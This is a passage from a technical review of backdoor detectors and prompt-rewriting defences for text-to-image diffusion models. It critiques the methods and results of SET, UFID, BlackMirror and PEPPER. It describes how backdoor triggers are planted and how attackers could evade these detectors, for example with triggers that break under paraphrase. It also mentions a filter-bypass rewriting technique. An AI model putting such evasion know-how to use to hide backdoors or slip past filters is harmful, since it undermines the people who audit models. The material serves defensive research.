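The proof is sound, but it assumes the difference in Γ and doesn't show that backdoors produce one. Captions about dogs and captions about boats would probably have slightly different coefficients even in an untampered model, so a difference alone is weak evidence of a trigger. The theorem also concerns only averages, so the coefficients for individual prompts in the two groups could overlap almost completely.

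A further problem is that SET's factors are nowhere near 1. Take two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 and values of 3 and 0, for which Γ is about 0.40:

| λ | Change predicted by Γ(λ − 1)² | Actual squared change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0034 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 14.3 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 143 | 0.13 |

The approximation is decent at a scaling factor of 1.1 but useless at 7, because a token can't get more than 100% of the attention, so the response soon stops changing as the factor grows. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result is local and describe the large factors as a practical way to strengthen the effect. The evidence for SET therefore has to come from its experiments.

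### How well SET worked

Li and colleagues tested SET on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with captions from MS-COCO:

| Attack | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| BadT2I | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| EvilEdit | 83.4% | 65.1% |
| IBA | 92.9% | 64.9% |
| *Average* | 95.1% | 84.8% |

SET's average AUROC is 9.1 percentage points higher than the best competing method's in the same tests. The IBA result matters most because IBA's trigger is implicit. SET ranks IBA prompts well, but its accuracy on them is low because its decision boundary is misplaced for many of them.

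As Li and colleagues note in the NDDL study, EvilEdit aligns the trigger's keys and values with the target's, which may explain why it is harder to rank. After the edit, "beautiful cat" should behave in cross-attention much as "zebra" does, and a prompt about a zebra reacts normally to scaling. The test may even have made EvilEdit look easier to rank than it is because, as in the TNC study, all the trigger-bearing captions mentioned a cat, while the clean ones were a random selection.

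Liu and Zhang ran SET in the same tests as NaviT2I and GrainPS. SET's average AUROC was 79.5%, and it caught 52.2% of trigger-bearing prompts with a false-positive rate of 8.4%. The table compares SET with NaviT2I in some of these tests.

| Attack | SET AUROC | Caught by SET | Caught by NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole image | 96.0% | 94.4% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, one-token trigger | 92.4% | 80.0% | 94.8% |
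| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 67.5% | 15.6% | 69.0% |
| Personalization | 74.6% | 32.6% | 100% |
| EvilEdit | 64.1% | 34.2% | 32.2% |
| IBA | 88.3% | 65.8% | 37.8% |
| Semantic-level attack | 69.7% | 18.2% | 27.6% |

SET keeps its advantage on IBA here, which is the best independent evidence for the method. But that advantage doesn't extend to every natural-sounding trigger. SET missed more than four-fifths of the semantic triggers and did even worse on BadT2I's sentence trigger, though it caught every trigger-bearing prompt in the other BadT2I setting. It also caught only 18% to 34% of trigger-bearing prompts in the four settings where the attacker hid the backdoor in a MasqLoRA or PoisonLoRA add-on.

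### Sensitivity to the settings

Li and colleagues also changed SET's settings one at a time. These are some of the results:

| Change | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 84.8% |
| All layers | 64.7% | 63.3% |
| Only layers that shrink the image | 57.9% | 68.8% |
| Only layers that enlarge the image | 56.0% | 59.4% |
| No scaling of self-attention | 33.8% | 51.8% |
| Only factors below 1 | 34.3% | 59.5% |
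| Only factors above 1 | 77.6% | 75.3% |
| 600 clean prompts | 37.8% | 54.9% |
| 800 clean prompts | 61.8% | 63.7% |
| 1,200 clean prompts | 44.5% | 62.1% |
| 1,500 clean prompts | 70.1% | 74.7% |

Using both weaker and stronger attention should help because they reveal different things, as in the "latte" example. Applying the factor before the softmax, as SET does, also matters. If SET multiplied the attention shares afterwards, the response would become λR, and every factor would give the same information about the size of R. That version had an AUROC of 45.7%.

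The results for the number of clean prompts are much harder to explain. Li and colleagues suggest that too few prompts describe normal behaviour poorly, while too many add variety and enlarge the sphere. That could explain a single peak, but not why AUROC falls by half when the defender adds 200 prompts and then partly recovers with another 300. A well-fitted sphere should barely change with 20% more data of the same kind. Chance differences between training runs seem a more likely cause, and repeating each test with several random starting points would show how large they are.

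Li and colleagues compared the 19 configurations on the same attacks that make up the headline average, and the default was best by more than 17 points. Known attacks therefore shaped SET's settings, as they did with TNC and NDDL, so the 95.1% is probably optimistic for an attack that wasn't used to choose them. Liu and Zhang's lower figures are consistent with this.

Ten of the 18 altered versions had an AUROC below 50%, meaning that they usually ranked clean prompts as more suspicious than trigger-bearing ones. A version that measured different denoising steps scored 14.3%. Reversing its ranking would give 85.7%, so the measurements still separated the two kinds of prompt well, but the trigger-bearing prompts were closer to the centre than the clean ones. This could happen if a trigger makes very different prompts behave alike, for instance because they all produce the same image. SET can't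 flag a prompt for being too close to the centre, and a defender with only clean prompts couldn't tell that the ranking had flipped.

Li and colleagues list "adaptive settings" among the conditions where SET beats other detectors, but they report no experiment with an attacker who tries to evade it. Such an attacker could run the scaled passes while training the backdoor and penalise any difference between the model's responses to clean and trigger-bearing prompts, without needing the defender's encoder. Similar penalties against TNC and NaviT2I damaged the images or the backdoor before they hid the backdoor, but those detectors measure other quantities, so the same may not be true of SET.

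## Detection from the images alone

SET and most of the earlier detectors use data from inside the model, and even TNC needs the model's noise estimates. A black-box detector has only prompts and images, but it can still check whether the image changes as expected when the prompt changes, and whether the image matches the prompt. UFID makes the first check, and BlackMirror combines the two. Neither can flag a prompt until the model has generated an image, but the service can still withhold that image from the user.

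### Trigger dominance in image classifiers

The first check comes from work on image classifiers. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, trained a network to classify handwritten digits but to output "7" whenever a small square appeared in the bottom right corner. They then blended a picture of an 8 with pictures of other digits. The network's output varied from blend to blend when the square was absent, but was always 7 when it was present.

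An attacker usually wants a trigger that works on any input, and STRIP exploits this property. Under this assumption, which Zhai and colleagues call trigger dominance, a defender can look for an unusually stable output without knowing the trigger.

STRIP measures stability with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For N blended images it calculates

H = (1/N) · Σₙ (−Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i for the nth blend. If the network is torn equally between 8 and 3, that blend has an entropy of 1. If it is 99.9% sure of one digit and gives the rest to another, the entropy is about 0.01. STRIP flags inputs with a low H.

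The formula doesn't quite match the explanation, because it measures how uncertain the network's prediction is for each blend, not whether the predictions agree. A network that classified four blends as 5, 3, 0 and 7 with high confidence would have an H near zero, and so would one that classified all four as 7 with high confidence. The method still works because an untampered network's prediction is usually uncertain when two digits are blended.

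The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold. They choose an acceptable false-positive rate and find the entropy below which that share of clean images falls. At a false-positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with the square and none of the trigger-bearing images in tests on small photographs and traffic signs.

Gao and colleagues also tried a backdoor that turned seven kinds of object into a horse but was meant not to affect ships and trucks. This trigger doesn't dominate, because it needs the right kind of object beside it. Clean and trigger-bearing images still differed in entropy overall, but the researchers concluded that a defender would need trigger-bearing examples to tell them apart. Similarly, BadT2I's object swap needs both the trigger and the word for the object, such as "motorbike".

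For text, Gao and colleagues suggested replacing words at random, since most replacements would leave the trigger in place. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) presents this idea as a general method that needs only a model's outputs. However, those outputs are class labels, which an image generator doesn't produce.

### UFID: adding unrelated phrases

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024; presented at AAAI 2025) compares images instead of using labels. Its detector works as a firewall between the user and the model. It makes several copies of the user's prompt and adds a random phrase, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", to the end of each. The model then generates an image for the original and for every copy. The added phrases should change the images if the prompt is clean, but if a trigger dominates the prompt, all the images should show the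 target.

UFID uses CLIP to calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of pictures. It then combines the similarities into one score, the graph density, and flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise the user receives the picture from the original prompt.

Suppose the detector adds three phrases to "boats on a lake", which gives four pictures and six pairs. The third phrase and the similarities below are invented.

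| Pair of pictures | Clean prompt | Trigger-bearing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original and "Iron Man" | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Original and "Kitchen Dish Washer" | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Original and "birthday cake" | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| "Iron Man" and "Kitchen Dish Washer" | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| "Iron Man" and "birthday cake" | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| "Kitchen Dish Washer" and "birthday cake" | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| *Average* | **0.75** | **0.94** |

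With a threshold of 0.85, UFID would pass the first prompt and flag the second. The default setting adds four phrases, so each check requires five images. Guan and colleagues found that results were stable with four or more phrases.

The choice of image encoder matters more. Against VillanDiffusion and Rickrolling, several versions of CLIP gave AUROCs between 89% and 97%, while an encoder trained to classify photographs gave 64% to 68%. Guan and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's broad training.

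### The density formula and the threshold

The published formula for the graph density is

DS = Σ S(m, n) / (|M|(|M| − 1)), summed over pairs with m < n

where S(m, n) is the similarity of pictures m and n. This isn't the average similarity. If |M| is the number of pictures, the example has six similarities but the formula divides their sum by 4 × 3 = 12. The scores become 0.375 and 0.47, and no prompt can score above 0.5.

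Guan and colleagues also use |M| for the number of added phrases, which is one less than the number of pictures. The example happens to work with this definition because 3 × 2 = 6. In the default setting, however, five pictures have ten pairs but the formula divides by 4 × 3 = 12, so the highest possible score would be about 0.83.

*BlackMirror* tests UFID on several attacks and reports similarities of up to 0.94, which is possible only with a plain average. The most likely explanation is an error in the formula. If the sum covered each pair in both orders, it would have twice as many terms and DS would be the average.

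A constant factor doesn't affect AUROC, because it leaves the ranking of the prompts unchanged. But UFID's threshold is on the scale of a plain average, so using it with the printed formula would probably flag nothing. The defender sets the threshold by generating images from a few clean prompts (20 by default), calculating each image's average similarity to the others, and taking the highest average.

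Even with the formula corrected, the threshold comes from pictures of 20 unrelated prompts, while a prompt's score comes from variations on that one prompt. Every variation of "boats on a lake" still mentions boats, so a clean prompt could easily score higher than the unrelated pictures do. Taking the highest average partly makes up for this. The problem may also have been hard to see in Guan and colleagues' tests, because their prompts all described celebrity faces or Pokémon, and even unrelated prompts of that kind produce similar pictures.

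### What UFID's theory assumes

Guan and colleagues support UFID with a theorem about noise-triggered backdoors in models that take no prompt. For these models, the detector perturbs an input by adding more random noise. The proof assumes that the generated images are normally distributed, with variance σ_c for clean inputs and σ_b for trigger-bearing ones.

If the added noise has the same variance as the starting noise, the total variance doubles. A lemma concludes that the variance of the finished pictures then falls by half:

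σ′_c = σ_c / 2 and σ′_b = σ_b / 2

Under the theorem, if σ_c is at least 2 larger than σ_b, then σ′_c is at least 1 larger than σ′_b. For example, if the variances start at 6 and 2, they end at 3 and 1.

The theorem is a weak foundation for the method because it assumes that clean images vary more than backdoored ones, an assumption the detector also depends on. According to the lemma, the perturbation makes both groups less varied and halves the gap between them.

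The lemma is also doubtful, because it requires a network trained on ordinary noise to accurately estimate noise with twice the variance. The published algorithm multiplies the added noise by 0.01, which raises the variance from 1 to 1.0001 instead of doubling it.

None of this covers text, because a program can't add Gaussian noise to a word. Guan and colleagues instead add phrases to the prompt and treat them as analogous to noise. This is sensible for a trigger that overrides the whole prompt. But adding "Iron Man" requests something new rather than slightly disturbing the prompt, and if a backdoor changes only one object, the model can still draw Iron Man.

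### UFID's results by attack

Guan and colleagues tested UFID on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with captions from two collections, one of celebrity faces and one of Pokémon.

| Attack | Target | AUROC, faces | AUROC, Pokémon | Recall, faces | Recall, Pokémon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed image of a cat | 96% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Rickrolling | Drawing of a bird | 90% | 91% | 84% | 85% |
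| Rickrolling | Black-and-white photo | 87% | 87% | 81% | 81% |
| Personalization | Cat toy | 82% | 81% | 72% | 77% |

Trigger dominance would predict this ranking. VillanDiffusion produces nearly the same image every time, while the bird drawings differ in detail. A personalization backdoor swaps one subject for another, but the added phrases can still change the rest of the scene.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID works less well when the backdoor's target images vary as much as ordinary ones. In an appendix, they show that it could hardly separate clean prompts from trigger-bearing ones when BadT2I turned motorbikes into bikes. A model can draw bikes in as many ways as motorbikes, so the images from a trigger-bearing prompt are no more alike than those from a clean one.

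*BlackMirror* gives figures for several kinds of target. These are average similarities among the pictures that UFID compares:

| Attack | Target | Clean prompts | Trigger-bearing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed image | 0.817 | 0.945 |
| Rickrolling | Cat | 0.799 | 0.931 |
| Rickrolling | Black-and-white style | 0.799 | 0.806 |
| BadT2I | Cat in place of a dog | 0.748 | 0.757 |
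| BadT2I | Patch | 0.748 | 0.767 |
| BadT2I | Black-and-white style | 0.748 | 0.764 |

The gap is about 0.13 for the first two and no more than 0.02 for the other four. A clean prompt about a narrow subject could easily score 0.02 above average, so those four would be hard to detect with any threshold. The result for Rickrolling's black-and-white style is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 87% in UFID's own tests. The two teams used different prompt collections, which may explain the difference.

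To handle BadT2I, Guan and colleagues added a second score, which measures how badly the picture fits the prompt:

Corre = −(similarity of the picture and the prompt, according to CLIP)

If the prompt mentions a motorbike and the picture shows a bike, the similarity should fall and the score should rise. The researchers added this score to a rescaled graph density and tested the sum on 100 generated prompts for each type of target. The AUROC was 94% for objects, 90% for patches and 86% for styles.

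These figures look too good for such a simple addition. *BlackMirror* reports that the same CLIP similarity fell only from 0.321 to 0.305 when BadT2I replaced a dog with a cat, and stayed at 0.320 or 0.321 when it added a patch. A small patch hardly affects how well the whole picture fits the prompt, so it isn't clear what the combined score detected.

### Evading the comparison

An attacker who knows about UFID could try to evade it by making the target pictures more varied. Guan and colleagues tested this by mixing clean pictures into the target set while planting a backdoor. As the share of clean pictures grew, detection got worse, but the outputs soon stopped resembling the attacker's image. The backdoor in this test had a noise trigger and one fixed target. An attacker who wants any bike, rather than one particular picture, can get varied outputs without mixing in clean pictures.

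A backdoor can also be designed to switch off when the prompt changes slightly, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did with IBA in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. They started with sentences that had a rare grammatical structure and made clean versions by adding, deleting and swapping words. They then trained the text encoder so that the original sentences produced the target and the clean versions produced normal pictures.

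When UFID adds "Iron Man" to one of IBA's prompts, the sentence loses the structure that acts as the trigger, and the model draws an ordinary picture. The original prompt still produces the target, but the other pictures vary as they would for a clean prompt. UFID flagged only 0.75% of IBA's prompts in Zhang and colleagues' tests. IBA's target replaces the whole picture, so UFID can miss obvious targets as well as subtle ones. UFID also needs the trigger to still work after words are added to the prompt.

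### BlackMirror: comparing the picture with the prompt

*BlackMirror*, published in March 2026, also varies the prompt but looks for a specific change in the picture. If a trigger turns a dog into a cat, the rest of the scene may vary, but the cat should appear every time. The first stage, MirrorMatch, lists how the picture differs from the prompt. The second, MirrorVerify, checks which of these differences persist from picture to picture.

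MirrorMatch uses two existing models and doesn't train either of them. Qwen-8B, a language model, lists the objects in the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can also read images, lists the objects in the picture five times, and the detector keeps those that appear in at least three of the lists. This vote removes background details that the model mentions only occasionally. The language model then decides which objects in the two lists are the same, and the detector sorts them into three groups:

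- safe objects, which are in both the prompt and the picture
- new objects, which are only in the picture
- lost objects, which are only in the prompt

The detector treats new and lost objects as suspicious, and objects that the model drew correctly as safe. For MirrorVerify, it makes variants of the prompt by randomly removing safe objects. This should leave any trigger in place, since the safe objects probably have nothing to do with it. The image model then draws five new pictures, and the detector asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B about each suspicious object, for example "Does this image contain a cat?"

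It doesn't use the answer itself but the raw scores, l, that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no":

s = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

For a new object, the stability score is the average of s over the five pictures. For a lost object, it is the average of 1 − s. The detector flags the prompt if any suspicious object has a stability score above 0.999.

The next table gives a worked example with invented scores for the prompt "[V] dog sleeps on a bed near the window", where "[V]" makes the model draw a cat instead of a dog.

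| Object | Group | Scores in the five new pictures | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | Safe | | |
| Window | Safe | | |
| Cat | New | 0.9999, 0.9998, 0.9997, 0.9999, 0.9997 | 0.9998 |
| Lamp | New | 0.98, 0.04, 0.91, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Dog | Lost | 0.0004, 0.0010, 0.0002, 0.0005, 0.0004 | 0.9995 |

The lamp appeared by chance and soon disappears, but the cat stays and the dog remains missing, so the detector flags the prompt. It can also show the defender that the model drew a cat where the user wanted a dog, which a similarity score can't show.

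The 0.999 threshold requires Qwen2.5-VL-7B to be nearly certain in almost every picture. If four pictures scored 1 and the fifth scored 0.99, the average would be 0.998 and the detector would ignore the object. For a single picture to score 0.999, the logit for "yes" must be about 6.9 higher than the logit for "no".

The detector uses separate questions for patches and styles. The patch question is whether any part of the picture looks pasted in. The style question has the model choose from six options (oil painting, watercolor, sketch, black-and-white, cyberpunk and pixel art) or answer "none". In these checks, a departure counts as stable if "yes" scores higher than "no", which is much less strict than the 0.999 threshold. The checks for objects, patches and styles use the same pictures, and the detector flags the prompt if any check finds a stable departure.

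A full check therefore takes six pictures, the original and five variants, compared with UFID's five.

### How well BlackMirror worked

BlackMirror's evaluation used Stable Diffusion v1.5 and prompts that a language model wrote in the style of photo captions. Half of the prompts contained triggers.

| Attack | Target | UFID recall | UFID false-positive rate | BlackMirror recall | BlackMirror false-positive rate |
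|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed image | 83.3% | 0% | 100% | 28.1% |
| Rickrolling | Cat in place of a dog | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Rickrolling | Black-and-white style | 64.5% | 68.4% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Personalization | Cat in place of a dog | 73.9% | 51.9% | 95.7% | 0% |
| EvilEdit | Zebra in place of a cat | 66.7% | 37.9% | 85.7% | 10.3% |
| BadT2I | Cat in place of a dog | 76.0% | 52.0% | 90.0% | 14.3% |
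| BadT2I | Patch | 84.0% | 60.0% | 96.0% | 16.0% |
| BadT2I | Black-and-white style | 88.0% | 60.0% | 96.0% | 28.0% |
| *Average* | | 79.5% | 48.8% | 95.4% | 15.1% |

UFID flagged almost half of the clean prompts, as one would expect from a threshold that is too low. Its average F1 was 72.3%, only a little better than flagging every prompt, compared with 89.5% for BlackMirror. UFID did better only on VillanDiffusion, where it had no false alarms and an F1 of 90.9%, against BlackMirror's 80.0%. Comparing whole images is a more direct test when the target is one fixed image.

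The results for EvilEdit are striking because this attack was among the hardest to detect from the model's internals. Even if the trigger leaves no unusual trace there, the zebra is visible in the image.

The tests were small, however. BlackMirror describes 200 prompts for each target, but the published rates fit groups of 50. For EvilEdit, the recall of 85.7% matches 18 out of 21 prompts, and the false-positive rate of 10.3% matches 3 out of 29. For VillanDiffusion, the recall matches 18 out of 18 and the false-positive rate matches 9 out of 32. A different result on one prompt would change each of these rates by three to six percentage points.

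The groups are probably uneven because of how the researchers labelled the prompts. They counted a prompt as clean if its trigger failed to produce the target, so the recall figures cover only successful attacks.

The size of the test also makes it hard to judge the threshold. For BadT2I's dog-to-cat swap, recall was 84% at a threshold of 0.99, 90% at 0.999 and 50% at 0.9999. A stricter threshold can't catch more prompts if the scores are the same, so the first two figures must come from different runs or different labels. The best threshold could be quite different for another pair of Qwen models or for other attacks.

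In a second round with new targets, BlackMirror's average F1 was 88.5%, close to the first result, while UFID's fell to 58.7%. But BlackMirror caught only 52% of the prompts in which BadT2I turned a motorbike into a bike. BlackMirror instructs its language model to treat two objects as the same if they are synonyms, if one is a kind of the other, or if they look alike in most pictures. "Bike" can mean a motorbike, so the first stage may not flag the swap for the second stage to check. Stricter matching would catch more of these swaps but would also flag harmless differences, such as "puppy" for "dog".

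Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average F1 of 69.3% when used directly as a detector, so the model alone doesn't explain BlackMirror's advantage. Using CLIP to compare separate regions of the image with the prompt gave 71.1%.

### Ordinary errors that look like backdoors

Image models often add things that aren't in the prompt and leave out things that are, and the model that reads the image also makes mistakes. BlackMirror measured how common these mismatches are by switching off MirrorVerify and flagging every prompt whose image did not seem to match it. The false-positive rate averaged 93.1% and was 100% for seven of the eight attacks. A mismatch between image and prompt is therefore almost worthless on its own as evidence of a backdoor.

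With MirrorVerify, the false alarm rate fell to 15.1%. Using more pictures generally lowered the rate. For VillanDiffusion, it fell from 56.3% with one new picture to 28.1% with five. For Rickrolling's black-and-white style, it was 20% with either one or five, so those false alarms were not random errors that more pictures could average out.

MirrorVerify can remove intermittent errors, but some errors persist. A model may draw a stethoscope on every doctor or balloons at every birthday party, or it may never draw an astrolabe, even when the prompt includes one. The stethoscope would count as a stable new object and the astrolabe as a stable lost one. Removing safe objects from the prompt wouldn't help, because the doctor would still be there or the astrolabe would still be missing. Since the same model reads every picture, it can also miss the same things each time.

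Style could cause even more false alarms. Many people download models adapted to draw everything in watercolor or pixel art. BlackMirror would treat that style as unrequested and flag every prompt that didn't mention it. The tests don't measure this because they used backdoored versions of a general-purpose model.

Unlike a habit, a backdoor stops when the trigger is gone. MirrorVerify tests only half of this difference, because it changes the harmless part of the prompt and tries to keep the trigger. A defender could add the opposite test by rewording the suspicious part, which often disables a trigger, and checking whether the departure disappears. Habits like the watercolor would remain, and so would the stethoscope as long as the new wording still described a doctor. The added test would require generating more images, and BlackMirror didn't try it.

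The second stage can also dismiss a real backdoor as an accident. Removing a safe object changes the structure of the sentence, so an implicit trigger like IBA's would probably stop working in the variants. The target would then appear in the first picture but not in the variants, like the lamp in the example. A trigger can also be a safe object. If an attacker chose "wooden table" as the trigger for a patch, the model would still draw the table, and MirrorVerify might remove it from the prompt. The tests included neither kind of trigger.

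BlackMirror needs no examples of trigger-bearing prompts for training, but it assumes that the defender knows the possible kinds of target. Its list of six styles includes all three that the researchers used as targets: black-and-white, pixel art and oil painting. If an attacker chose stained glass, the correct answer from the list would be "none", and the style check would find nothing. A defender can lengthen the list or add another check, but each addition gives clean prompts another way to raise an alarm. With three independent checks that each flag 5% of clean prompts, the whole detector would flag about 14%.

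## Rewriting or screening the prompt text

The detectors described so far all run at least part of the image model. Other defences work on the text before the model receives it. They can reword every prompt in the hope of breaking any trigger, flag prompts whose text looks suspicious, or reword a prompt and then pass it to a detector.

If rewording alone works, the user gets an ordinary picture, but nobody learns that the model has a backdoor. If it fails, the user gets the attacker's picture without a warning. Rewording also changes every clean prompt, so it inconveniences all users, whereas a detector inconveniences only those whose prompts it flags.

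### Small edits to every prompt

Chew and colleagues (2024) put a small editing program in front of the text encoder. It first uses a dictionary to replace look-alike characters with the English letters they resemble. It can then swap words for synonyms or translate some of them, so that "white cat" becomes "white gato". Finally, it deletes, inserts or swaps letters at random. It normally leaves stopwords alone and doesn't alter the same word twice.

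The table follows an invented prompt that contains two possible triggers, a Cyrillic o and the phrase "beautiful car".

| Edit | Prompt afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | a photo of a beautiful car (with a Cyrillic o in "photo") |
| Look-alike replacement | a photo of a beautiful car (all Latin letters) |
| Synonym replacement | a photo of a beautiful automobile |
| Random character edit | a photo of a beautful automobile |

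The first edit removes the Cyrillic o, and the second breaks up "beautiful car". The misspelling would have broken up the phrase even without the synonym.

Chew and colleagues tested the edits on three attacks in Stable Diffusion v1.4:

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Either of two letters that look like an o | 100% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% |
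| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | 100% | 30% |
| Personalization | "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% |
| Personalization | "[V]" | 100% | 0% |

The result for Rickrolling is expected, because the prompt no longer contains a trigger once the dictionary has restored the ordinary letter. It is weak evidence about triggers that use characters the dictionary doesn't cover, such as emojis.

The other results depend on advance knowledge of the attack, because Chew and colleagues chose different settings for each one. They set the program to alter half the words for Rickrolling and all of them for "latte coffee", and they used synonyms only against "mignneko". They acknowledge that a single set of settings would be more realistic and leave finding one to future work. A defender who doesn't know the attack would probably have to apply the strongest edits to every prompt.

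### Why a small edit can be enough

The text embeddings explain what happens with the personalization backdoors. The attack moves only the trigger's embedding close to that of "chow chow", so changing the trigger to "beautiful automobile" gives the model an embedding that still means a car. Chew and colleagues found much the same with Rickrolling, which had moved the embedding of the look-alike letter close to that of the target prompt, "A lightning strike".

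VillanDiffusion doesn't change the text encoder, so the trigger's embedding doesn't move. Chew and colleagues therefore looked at attention maps for this attack and found that the trigger no longer took over the other words' attention after the prompt was edited.

The maps show what happens when the defence works, but they do not explain why VillanDiffusion still succeeded in more than a quarter of cases. Perhaps a slightly misspelled trigger keeps an embedding close to the original's, and the altered denoising network responds to both.

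### The cost to clean prompts

Chew and colleagues measured image quality with Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of generated pictures with those of real ones, and where lower is better. On 3,000 clean captions of celebrity faces, FID fell in every test, for instance from 41.4 to 31.3 with the Rickrolling model. Chew and colleagues conclude that the edits do acceptably little damage to the meaning of the prompts.

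FID can't support that conclusion because it doesn't compare each picture with its caption. If a misspelling makes the model leave out someone's glasses, the picture can still look like a good photograph of a face. It would also be odd if misspelled prompts produced better pictures than correct ones.

Zhang and colleagues later tested strong perturbation by setting their program to alter every eligible word, the same proportion Chew and colleagues had used against "latte coffee". Agreement between clean prompts and their pictures fell from 23.4 to 13.3 on CLIP and from 60.8 to 3.3 on BLIP, while an implicit trigger still worked about 35% of the time. The edits that work best on stubborn triggers can therefore ruin ordinary users' pictures.

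### PEPPER: different words for the same picture

In November 2025, the same group proposed a more thorough kind of rewriting in *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025). It is based on the observation that a backdoor can also respond to phrases close to its trigger. In a model where EvilEdit had tied "beautiful cat" to a zebra, "pretty neko" ("neko" is Japanese for cat) still produced the zebra.

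EvilEdit leaves the trigger's embedding unchanged and edits the matrices that multiply it. A matrix gives similar results for similar inputs, so phrases that resemble the trigger also drift toward the target. This is why the earlier finding that a trigger's neighbours are safe doesn't apply to EvilEdit.

PEPPER therefore substitutes words that are far from the original in meaning but would look much the same in a picture. It asks GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to rewrite each prompt as a slightly longer sentence that uses such words and adds small, unobtrusive details. The instruction gives "watermelon juice" as a substitute for "blood". Chew and colleagues took this technique from a method for getting forbidden pictures past content filters, so a service that uses PEPPER should also run its own filter on the original prompt.

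These are parts of some published rewrites:

| Original prompt | Part of the rewrite |
|---|---|
| A photo of beautiful car | "a stunning metallic chariot" |
| A stone tower in a village, followed by "latte coffee" | "a cup of creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage" |
| A bathroom sink with a mirror, followed by "[V]" | "a porcelain washbasin topped with a generous glass panel" |
| a photo of sks | "sleek, matte-black sporting rifles" |

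A trigger without a meaning, like "[V]", disappears because there is nothing to paraphrase. The last rewrite also removes its trigger, SKS, but because SKS is the name of a rifle, GPT-4.1 described a workbench with rifles and ammunition boxes.

### Do longer prompts weaken a trigger?

The added details are meant to dilute the trigger. If all tokens got equal attention, a one-token trigger's share would fall from 25% in a four-token prompt to 5% in a twenty-token prompt.

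However, a successful trigger may get far more than an equal share of attention. If its attention score is 6 and every other token scores 0, softmax gives the trigger 99.3% of the attention among four tokens and 95.5% among twenty. Dilution should therefore work on weak triggers but have little effect on dominant ones.

Chew and colleagues tested short prompts, such as "a photo of beautiful car", and long ones made from 100 MS-COCO captions. The table shows attack success as measured with CLIP.

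| Attack | Trigger | Short, no defence | Short, PEPPER | Long, no defence | Long, PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Look-alike letter (Oriya) | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Rickrolling | Look-alike letter (Armenian) | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 97% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| VillanDiffusion | "sks" | 56% | 0% | 43% | 3% |
| VillanDiffusion | "[V]" | 100% | 10% | 50% | 17% |
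| Personalization | "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Personalization | "[V]" | 100% | 1% | 21% | 0% |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | 100% | 32% | 2% | 3% |
| EvilEdit | "mb pen" | 100% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

Most attacks became weaker in long prompts even without a defence, but length may not be the only reason. In the published samples, the trigger follows an unrelated caption as a separate phrase, as in "A series of photos showing a person laying on a bed. beautiful cat". The model may never draw the cat, so there would be nothing to turn into a zebra. Wang and colleagues' EvilEdit backdoor succeeded 80% of the time in the DAA experiments, so its drop to almost zero in undefended long prompts probably has more to do with how these prompts were built. Because of that drop, PEPPER's low figures for EvilEdit on long prompts are no evidence that PEPPER works.

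The short prompts are more informative. PEPPER almost completely stopped Rickrolling, the personalization backdoors and EvilEdit's "mb pen". It did worse on triggers whose meaning survives in the new wording. "Beautiful cat" still worked in about a third of cases, and "latte coffee" in all of them. Chew and colleagues illustrate the method with the trigger it handles worst, in a diagram that shows "beige beverage" outside the region affected by "latte coffee".

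None of these triggers was implicit. A complete rewrite would often destroy a trigger that depends on sentence structure, but it might not help if the trigger were the scene itself, since PEPPER tries to keep the scene.

The quality figures also don't fully support the claim that PEPPER preserves generation quality. On long prompts, it raised FID by 8 to 10 points with every backdoored model, for instance from 23.4 to 31.8 with Rickrolling. On short prompts, FID roughly tripled for "mb pen", from 12.1 to 38.0. Chew and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to harmless differences in style, because "a photo of a beautiful car" can describe many pictures. That is a fair point about FID, but replacing a car with a chariot changes the content as well as the style. Comparing each picture with the user's original prompt would have been more useful.

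### Pairing PEPPER with a detector

PEPPER's output is an ordinary caption, so a detector can check it like any other prompt and may catch triggers that PEPPER misses. These are some of the results on long prompts, again judged by CLIP:

| Trigger | T2IShield | UFID | PEPPER | PEPPER and T2IShield | PEPPER and UFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian look-alike letter | 16% | 71% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
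| "latte coffee" | 95% | 0% | 81% | 52% | 9% |
| "[V]" (VillanDiffusion) | 34% | 17% | 17% | 11% | 6% |
| "beautiful car" | 40% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

PEPPER combined with UFID does well on all four triggers. PEPPER alone misses "latte coffee", but that trigger produces the same image every time, which is what UFID tests for. T2IShield helps less with this trigger, possibly because its search ends at a single token and the trigger has two words.

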